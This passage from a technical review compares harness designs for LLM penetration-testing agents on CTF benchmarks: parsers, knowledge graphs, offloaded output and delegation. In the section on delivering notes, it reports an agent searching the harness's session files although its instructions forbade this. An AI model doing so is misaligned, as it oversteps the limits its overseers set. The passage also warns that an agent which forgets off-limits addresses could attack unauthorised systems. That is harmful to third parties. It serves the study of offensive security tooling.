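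Here too, the effect of parsing is unclear, because CheckMate also had a different planner and a set of predefined commands, and the researchers didn't test it without its fixed rules. In a related experiment, they told Claude Code to keep its plan in a JSON file and update it after every command. The median cost fell from $1.43 to $1.11, compared with $0.56 for CheckMate. But the model maintained the file itself, so this experiment tested a structured plan rather than a parser.

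A planner of this kind also depends heavily on accurate facts. Conventional planners treat any fact missing from their list as false, which again confuses "not tested" with "no". CheckMate reduces this problem by marking an action's result as unknown until the action has run. But its published algorithm adds facts and never removes them, so one wrong fact could affect every later decision. Wang and colleagues themselves describe fixed sets of skills and states as too restrictive for penetration testing.

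### Combining several tools in a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph stores facts as points and the relationships between them as links. Peng and colleagues describe PTFusion, whose graph contains hosts, ports and vulnerabilities. The system uses the graph to remove duplicates and combine results from several tools. If Nmap found port 8081 on host 21 and a web scanner found a login page there, the graph could link both results to the same host. The agent would then not have to search its history for two separate reports.

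The difficulty is deciding which results belong together. One tool may identify a server by its address and another by a website's name, and several websites can share an address. Merging all results for one address could attribute one site's weakness to another, while keeping them separate could make the agent test the same server twice.

Two scan results can also conflict without either being wrong, because a port's state depends on where the scan is run from. A graph that keeps only one state per port would lose one of the results. Deng and colleagues' database of findings gives each entry a timestamp and a link to the step that produced it. If the database keeps both entries, an agent could use these details to see why they differ.

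Peng and colleagues tested LuaN1ao, which uses graphs as PTFusion does, but they did not test PTFusion itself. LuaN1ao scored 83 out of 130, the second-highest total, and earned the most points on hard challenges. One of its graphs links evidence to hypotheses and confirmed vulnerabilities. The researchers credit this graph with helping LuaN1ao combine several findings in challenge 066.

LuaN1ao's graph contains conclusions as well as copied values, because the framework summarises what each sub-task established. A wrong conclusion can enter the graph in the same form as a correct one. The agent may also fail to use what it has found. In challenge 005, LuaN1ao often kept trying to gain higher privileges after it had succeeded, and overlooked important information collected from the homepage.

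### Errors that parsers introduce

A new version of a tool may change its output format. Suppose an update to the scanner renames the "version" field to "release". A strict parser would stop with an error, and somebody would probably notice. A lenient parser would leave the field empty, so its output would have no version number for any service on the 40 hosts. A model reading the raw text would probably understand the new name.

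An interrupted scan creates a similar problem. If the scanner stops after 30 hosts, a strict parser may reject the unfinished XML file. If the harness then returns an empty list, the agent loses the results for those 30 hosts and may conclude that the network has no hosts.

Running the agent again is unlikely to reveal a parser error, because the same code will make the same mistake, whereas a model may misread a line in one run and read it correctly in the next. But parsers are easier to test and correct. A developer can run the parser on saved output whenever the tool changes, and the harness can compare the number of host records with the total the scanner reports.

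Discarded free text is harder to detect, because the parser may be working as intended. For example, Tinyctfer's record "Payload 8: BLOCKED" left out the server's explanation. The framework requires its agent to test for vulnerabilities through a Python tool instead of using terminal commands directly, and the agent's script worked like a parser whose schema has only a label field. The missing message began "Sorry you can't use:" and would have taken only about ten tokens to keep.

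A parser could avoid this loss by including the original message with the label, at least when a test fails. For long output, it could include only the text that didn't fit any field. This would use more tokens but help the model detect when the schema is inadequate.

Parsers can also make weak evidence look certain. PentestGPT v2 bases its confidence scores on expected patterns in tool output. If sqlmap, a tool that tests how websites handle database queries, prints the word "injectable", the system treats a vulnerability as confirmed and gives it a score of 0.8. But the sentence "this parameter does not appear to be injectable" contains the same word. The system's parser may check for more than the word, but one that checked only for the word would turn this negative result into a positive one.

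Deng and colleagues' system averages the scores along a line of attack. In their example, four steps score 0.3, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.8, for an average of 0.475. If such an error had raised the last score from 0.3 to 0.8, the correct average would be 0.35. Evidence has a weight of 0.3 in the system's difficulty estimate, so the error would make the attack look only about 0.04 easier on a scale from 0 to 1. This would rarely change the plan by itself. The greater danger is that the agent would see a vulnerability marked as confirmed and keep trying to exploit it.

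### When the harness matches the wrong text

Harnesses also use fixed code to interpret the model's replies, and this can end a run by mistake. In challenge 018, the sub-agent framework searched the model's text for anything that looked like a flag. It found the placeholder "flag{...}" and ended the run, although the model had not offered it as the answer. Similarly, in challenge 014, CHYing's monitoring code found a placeholder in the agent's text and submitted it automatically.

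Peng and colleagues consider these errors avoidable, and a typed interface would help prevent them. If the model had to submit a flag through a separate command, the harness wouldn't need to search the model's ordinary text for one. The model could still submit the wrong string, but the harness would no longer treat a passing remark as an answer.

XBow-Competition's code similarly treats any reply without a tool call as a sign that the model has finished. On some challenges, GPT-5.2 stopped exploring after only about 20 of the 100 permitted rounds and began to summarise its work. Those summaries may have marked the end of the attempt or just a pause to take stock, but the framework handled both the same way. An explicit "finished" command would remove the ambiguity.

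### Do plain terminals work as well?

Two of the specialised frameworks in Peng and colleagues' survey were built on the general coding agents that the survey used as baselines. The table compares all four systems running on DeepSeek-Chat-v3.2.

| System | Easy (of 36) | Medium (of 54) | Hard (of 40) | Total (of 130) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 28 | 36 | 5 | 69 |
| Tinyctfer, built on Claude Code | 34 | 24 | 10 | 68 |
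| Kimi CLI | 34 | 33 | 5 | 72 |
| XBow-Competition, built on Kimi CLI | 34 | 33 | 10 | 77 |

Claude Code and Tinyctfer have almost the same total score. Tinyctfer had three more successful attempts on easy challenges and one more on hard ones, but four fewer on medium ones. With two attempts per challenge, these differences could easily be due to chance. The scores are not evidence that Tinyctfer's restrictions helped overall or did much harm.

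The other pair, Kimi CLI and XBow-Competition, provides less evidence about tool interfaces because the two differ mainly in their prompts and access to a knowledge base. Their scores differ by one success on a hard challenge. Without its knowledge base, XBow-Competition scored 71, one point less than plain Kimi CLI.

Peng and colleagues argue that plain terminals let the model choose how to work, while Tinyctfer's scripts slowed each test. Tinyctfer took an average of 683 seconds to solve an easy challenge, compared with 409 for plain Claude Code. It was faster on medium challenges, averaging 551 seconds to Claude Code's 670, but it solved fewer of them, so the two averages cover different challenges.

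Adding more tools doesn't necessarily help. CyberStrike scored 55 with 30 tools and 58 with 115 tools. The larger version failed both attempts at challenge 004, which the smaller version solved at least once. It spent most of its rounds on basic tools and never called the specialised one that suited the task.

Some evidence favours specialised tools. GPT-5.2 scored 74 with CTFSOLVER, which provides more of them, and 55 with XBow-Competition, where it relied heavily on writing Python scripts. Peng and colleagues attribute the difference to the tools, but XBow-Competition's stopping rule probably contributed. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94 with XBow-Competition and 84 with CTFSOLVER, so the advantage of CTFSOLVER's tools doesn't hold for every model.

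In *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026) compared Claude Code with three agents of their own on 30 web challenges. Claude Code, using Claude Opus 4.5, solved 19 in one run. Each of their agents, using GPT-5, also solved 19, but over three runs. The most elaborate succeeded in 53 of 90 attempts, or about 18 challenges per run. It used fewer steps than Claude Code and cost $0.59 per challenge instead of $1.26.

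These results show that an agent with a plain terminal can match more specialised designs, but they aren't evidence against typed tools. All the agents could run any shell command, and Bouchari and colleagues varied how actions were planned and checked, not the format of the output. The models also differed, so it's hard to attribute the savings to the design.

Wang and colleagues' comparison has the same problem. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 easily outperformed the earlier specialised systems, which used the weaker model o4-mini. When the researchers ran Claude Code with o4-mini, it never confirmed an exploitable weakness. At least part of the plain terminal's advantage over those systems therefore came from the stronger model.

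A direct test would use the same model and tools and change only whether the model reads raw output, parsed records or both. Giving the agent both seems the most promising option for tools with stable formats. In the 40-host scan, the parsed records would make OldServer easier to notice, and the agent could check the raw output if a field was empty or a result looked wrong.

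## Is it better to store the full output and let the agent search it?

An agent can check a parsed record against the raw output only if the harness has kept that output. With output offloading, the harness saves the full result outside the context and gives the model a pointer to it and a way to search it. This is safer than truncating or summarising alone, because the agent can still find a line it missed at first. But in controlled comparisons from 2026, none of which used security tasks, storing output rarely improved results by itself, and agents often ignored the stored material.

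### How offloading works

Pydantic's library checks the size of each result as soon as a tool returns it. If the result reaches the size limit, the library writes all of it to a file and gives the model an identifier for the file, a preview and, for structured data, a one-line sketch of the layout. The model also gets a tool for reading the file. It can request a number of lines from a given position, counted from the start or the end, or search for an exact piece of text. The library limits how much one reading can return.

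By default, the library stores structured data as one long line. The reading tool divides files into pages by line, so the first page covers the whole file and the second is empty. A developer can choose a layout with one record per line instead. A search for "OldServer" in the invented 40-host scan would then return the whole record, including the host.

Other harnesses build the preview differently. The one in *Knowledge Graphs as Files* (2026) saves the output of every shell command to a file. If the output is long, the model sees its beginning and end, with a notice between them giving the full size and the file's location. *LCM* (2026) describes a system that lists the fields of a structured file or the functions in a program, and has a model summarise any other text. A summary of the scan might still leave out OldServer, but the agent could find it in the file.

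*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a system that saves outputs of more than 8,000 characters to files and gives the agent a hint, adapted to its tools, about how to read the rest. Saving these outputs to files extended a typical session from 15–20 turns to 30–40 before the context overflowed. This shows that offloading frees space, but not that the agent completes more tasks.

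### What a saved copy preserves

Suppose the agent overlooks line 1,012 of the scan and, 50 turns later, finds a configuration file on another machine that mentions OldServer. If the harness saved the full scan, the agent can find the line with one search for that name, but it has to scan the network again if the harness cut the line. Summaries have a similar weakness because, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out, a summariser interprets the text before anyone knows which details will matter.

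A saved copy is complete only if the harness didn't alter the text first. Pydantic's library has an option to remove escape codes before measuring and shortening a result. With that option on, the saved file would probably also be missing the colours that LinPEAS uses to rank its findings.

The library saves each retry separately, so old copies can conflict with newer ones, and the agent needs to know when each scan ran. By default, the library never deletes these files. This lets a later agent use them, but after a penetration test they may contain a client's passwords.

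### When offloading saves money

Agents seem to need only a small part of the output they receive. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) analyses benchmark runs in which agents later used an average of 27 per cent of the tokens in tool output and never used any part of 36 per cent of the outputs. These figures measure what the agents used, which may differ from what they should have used. If an agent overlooked an important line, that line would count as unused.

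Offloading reduces the total number of input tokens if

(s − p − kr) × n > kC

where s is the size of the result, p is the size of the preview, k is the number of times the agent goes back to the file, r is the number of tokens each reading returns, n is the number of requests still to come, and C is the size of the context that the harness resends for each extra reading.

For the 30,000-token scan, suppose the preview and each of three readings take 500 tokens, 100 requests remain and the context contains 50,000 tokens. Offloading saves 2.8 million tokens, while the three readings use an extra 150,000. The saving is smaller for a result of 2,500 tokens, about the size at which Pydantic's library starts saving to files. If the agent needs to read that file once, offloading reduces total token use only when at least 34 requests remain. If it never needs the file again, offloading saves tokens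 from the next request.

### Searching the 40-host scan

The agent has to know what to look for. Suppose each of the 40 hosts has five open ports, so the scan lists 200 open ports, one per line. If the agent searches for well-known products such as Apache, OpenSSH and Samba, it finds plenty of current versions and has no reason to look further. The table compares this search with other ways to read the saved scan, using invented numbers of matching lines.

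| What the agent does | Text it receives | Does it see OldServer? |
|---|---|---|
| Reads a preview of the first 100 lines | 1,500 tokens | No |
| Searches for Apache, OpenSSH and Samba | 100 lines, 1,500 tokens | No |
| Searches for "http" | 80 lines, 1,200 tokens | Yes, among 79 other web servers |
| Reads 200 lines at a time from the start | 18,000 tokens by the sixth page | Yes, if it gets that far |
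| Counts identical open-port lines and lists the rarest first | 12 lines, about 200 tokens | Yes, at the top |

The last method, like the parser rule that lists rare services, doesn't require the agent to guess a name. The agent should count only the lines for open ports, because each host's address also appears just once and would add 40 irrelevant lines to the top of the list.

A search that returns only the matching line gives the agent the port but not the host. Line 1,012 is the twelfth line of its host's entry, so the agent has to read back at least 11 lines to find the address.

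Keyword searches fail often enough in programming to suggest a practical problem. In *Agents Don't Paginate*, Petrova, Mazniak and State (2026) simulated a coding agent using words from a bug report to search for the file it needed to change. The search missed the file in 221 of 500 tasks. In one case, the report shared no words with the file's path. The simulation kept at most 50 files per task, which may explain some of the misses. A real agent could also try other words after a failed search.

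### Filtering before the model reads the text

An agent can also filter output inside the command that produces it, for example by sending the scanner's report through grep, which keeps only lines that match a chosen pattern. This needs no extra request or special tool, but the harness receives and saves only the filtered text. Having the scanner write its full report to a file and then filtering that is safer. If the filter was a poor choice, the agent can try another without repeating the scan.

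Instead of using a simple filter, the agent can write a short program that processes the saved output and prints only the answer. The program could count the rare lines in the table, compare two scans, or match the services with a list of known vulnerabilities. In *Knowledge Graphs as Files*, the agent's code can search a saved output or combine it with other evidence. A mistake in the code can hide a line, just as a faulty parser can, but the original output is still there to check.

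Letting the agent search stored output suits models that write commands well. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, replaced an agent's specialised file and search tools with a plain shell. The largest Nemotron-3 model solved 3.6 percentage points more tasks on one benchmark and 5.6 points more on another, and its costs fell by 53 and 30 per cent. It seemed to do more in each command. The smallest model solved 15.0 and 10.1 points fewer, partly because it kept calling the removed tools. The experiment changed the whole set of tools, so these figures don't isolate the effect of filtering.

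### Do agents go back to what they stored?

Petrova and colleagues studied logs from software that connects coding agents to services such as project trackers. When a response was too long, agents could request the next part, but none did. The researchers saw this in the logs of only one product and couldn't confirm it elsewhere.

Agents search again more often when the harness suggests how. *TurnCost* (2026) examines 600 coding runs in which the harness truncated 518 outputs. Agents narrowed their query in the next step after 76.9 per cent of the 468 truncations that came with advice, such as using grep, and after 44.0 per cent of the 50 that came without it. The second group is small, and the advice may not be the only difference between the groups. Still, an offloading notice that suggests a specific search seems more likely to work than one that gives only a file's location.

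The best evidence from hacking agents concerns notes that an agent writes to keep findings outside its context. Peng and colleagues found that Tinyctfer's agent often wrote notes, but only two logs show it reading them. In one, it read them in the final round to summarise the test. In the other, the run mentioned earlier, the notes led it to keep trying an unsuccessful type of attack. Neither reading seems to have helped it find a flag.

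Agents in the survey also made little use of searchable collections of attack knowledge. LuaN1ao's agents searched theirs in 22 of 44 logs, and Cruiser's in 9. But removing these collections raised LuaN1ao's score by 7 points and Cruiser's by 15, so ignoring stored text isn't always a mistake.

SickHackShark's harness adds the important notes to every request instead of leaving the decision to the model. Peng and colleagues credit these notes with helping SickHackShark combine the weaknesses in challenge 022. Such notes have to be short, because 1,000 tokens of notes would add 165,000 tokens over a run of 165 requests.

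In *Delivery, Not Storage*, Saha (2026) argues that harnesses for coding agents should work this way, and proposes attaching a trigger to each note. In a penetration test, for example, the harness could show a note about host 21 whenever the agent's command contains that host's address. This would use fewer tokens than repeating every note, but it could miss a connection between two hosts.

Saha also ran a test without such notes, in which ten facts that appeared only in the conversation were lost at the first summary and were missing from 106 of 108 summaries. Late in the test, the agent began searching the harness's session files for them, although its instructions forbade this. An agent may therefore search stored text readily when it knows something is missing.

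An agent is less likely to search for a rule it has forgotten. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 real coding sessions and found that summaries dropped 36.8 per cent of instructions about what to leave alone, compared with 6.2 per cent of instructions about what to build. A hacking agent that forgets which addresses are off limits could attack a system outside the authorised test. A saved copy of the rule won't prevent this if the agent never opens it, so the harness should repeat such limits in every request.

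### Giving the output to a second agent

The main agent can also ask a second agent, with its own context, to read a long output and report back. The main agent then continues with its own history, unlike in CHAP's handovers, where one agent replaces another. Ten requests with the whole scan in the second agent's context would use about 300,000 tokens on the scan, compared with almost five million if the scan stayed in the main agent's context for a whole run.

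The second agent's report is a summary, so it can omit line 1,012 or assign the service to the wrong host. But the second agent can search the file several times before it answers, and the main agent can later ask a different question about the same file. The result depends heavily on the first question. Asking "Which hosts run a vulnerable version of Apache?" would miss OldServer, while asking "Which services differ from the rest?" would probably find it.

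Whether agents delegate depends on the model. XBow-Competition includes a second agent, but in the survey the main agent didn't use it until the researchers switched the framework to Claude Opus 4.6. In challenge 018, Opus identified the type of vulnerability and then delegated the attack on one page to the second agent. The second agent succeeded, which Peng and colleagues attribute to its context not containing the main agent's failed attempts.

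This is weak evidence for delegating long outputs, because the second agent received a sub-task rather than a scan to read. A fresh context also wasn't essential, since Gemini 3.1 Pro solved the same challenge in the same framework without calling the second agent. Salle and colleagues left a comparison of delegation and summaries to future work.

### Controlled comparisons from 2026

Fan and colleagues made the most closely matched comparison. Both of their designs removed old tool outputs from the context, but one also saved them and let the model retrieve them. Across 32 combinations of model, benchmark and context size, the design with retrieval did better in 15, worse in 14 and equally well in three. On average, the share of tasks it solved was 0.36 percentage points lower.

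The models rarely used the retrieval tool. They called it about once every two tasks with the smallest context limit, 32,000 tokens, and about once every 140 tasks with 128,000. The design also differs from offloading a new scan, because the model had already seen each output before the harness removed it, and could retrieve the output by number but not search it. The harness first cut every result to 24,000 characters, so a saved copy of the 40-host scan would probably have been incomplete.

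Salle and colleagues compared ordinary summaries with summaries plus a file containing the whole earlier history. Adding the file did not clearly improve results on any of three benchmarks. On the one that involves reproducing research papers, GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24, although this comparison covers only three papers with two runs each. Salle and colleagues argue that losing details in a summary does less harm on such benchmarks because the agent's work is already on disk, and it can recover most of what was dropped by rereading its own files.

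*Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, 2026) shows that storing the full output outside the context can reduce accuracy. Agents answered 158 questions by running a chemistry simulator. The harness either pasted the simulator's report into the context or saved it and returned a table of contents. When the report was saved instead of pasted, accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and 7.9 for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.4 and two Claude models showed no detectable change.

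The GPT models did not open the saved report in 42 to 60 per cent of runs. They usually answered from a smaller results file they had asked the simulator to produce, which contained the same values with more digits. In one case, the report gave an acidity of 2.751 and the smaller file gave 2.75065. The agent truncated this to 2.750 and chose the wrong answer. Telling the models to round correctly didn't help, but telling them to answer from the report almost eliminated the problem. With that instruction, GPT-5.4 was about eight points more accurate than when the harness pasted in the report. Pasting in only the reports that fitted also restored most of the lost accuracy.

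A hacking agent could make a similar mistake. If it saves a short list of open ports without product names and later consults only that list, it will miss OldServer, even though the full scan is in another file. The harness could indicate which file is complete, as Zhang and colleagues did.

Results from other tasks are mixed. According to Zhang and colleagues, *Is Grep All You Need?* (2026) reports that delivering search results as files lowered accuracy in nine of ten combinations of harness and model. They also cite work in which storing a database's description in files slightly helped the strongest models but hurt open ones. In other work they cite, files helped when the material was far larger than the context window, as it is with an oversized fuzzing result like the one in challenge 088.

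These comparisons may understate the value of storage for hacking agents, which can't repeat an old scan as easily as a coding agent can reopen a file. But a coding agent often starts with a bug report that suggests what to search for, while a hacking agent may have only the scan.
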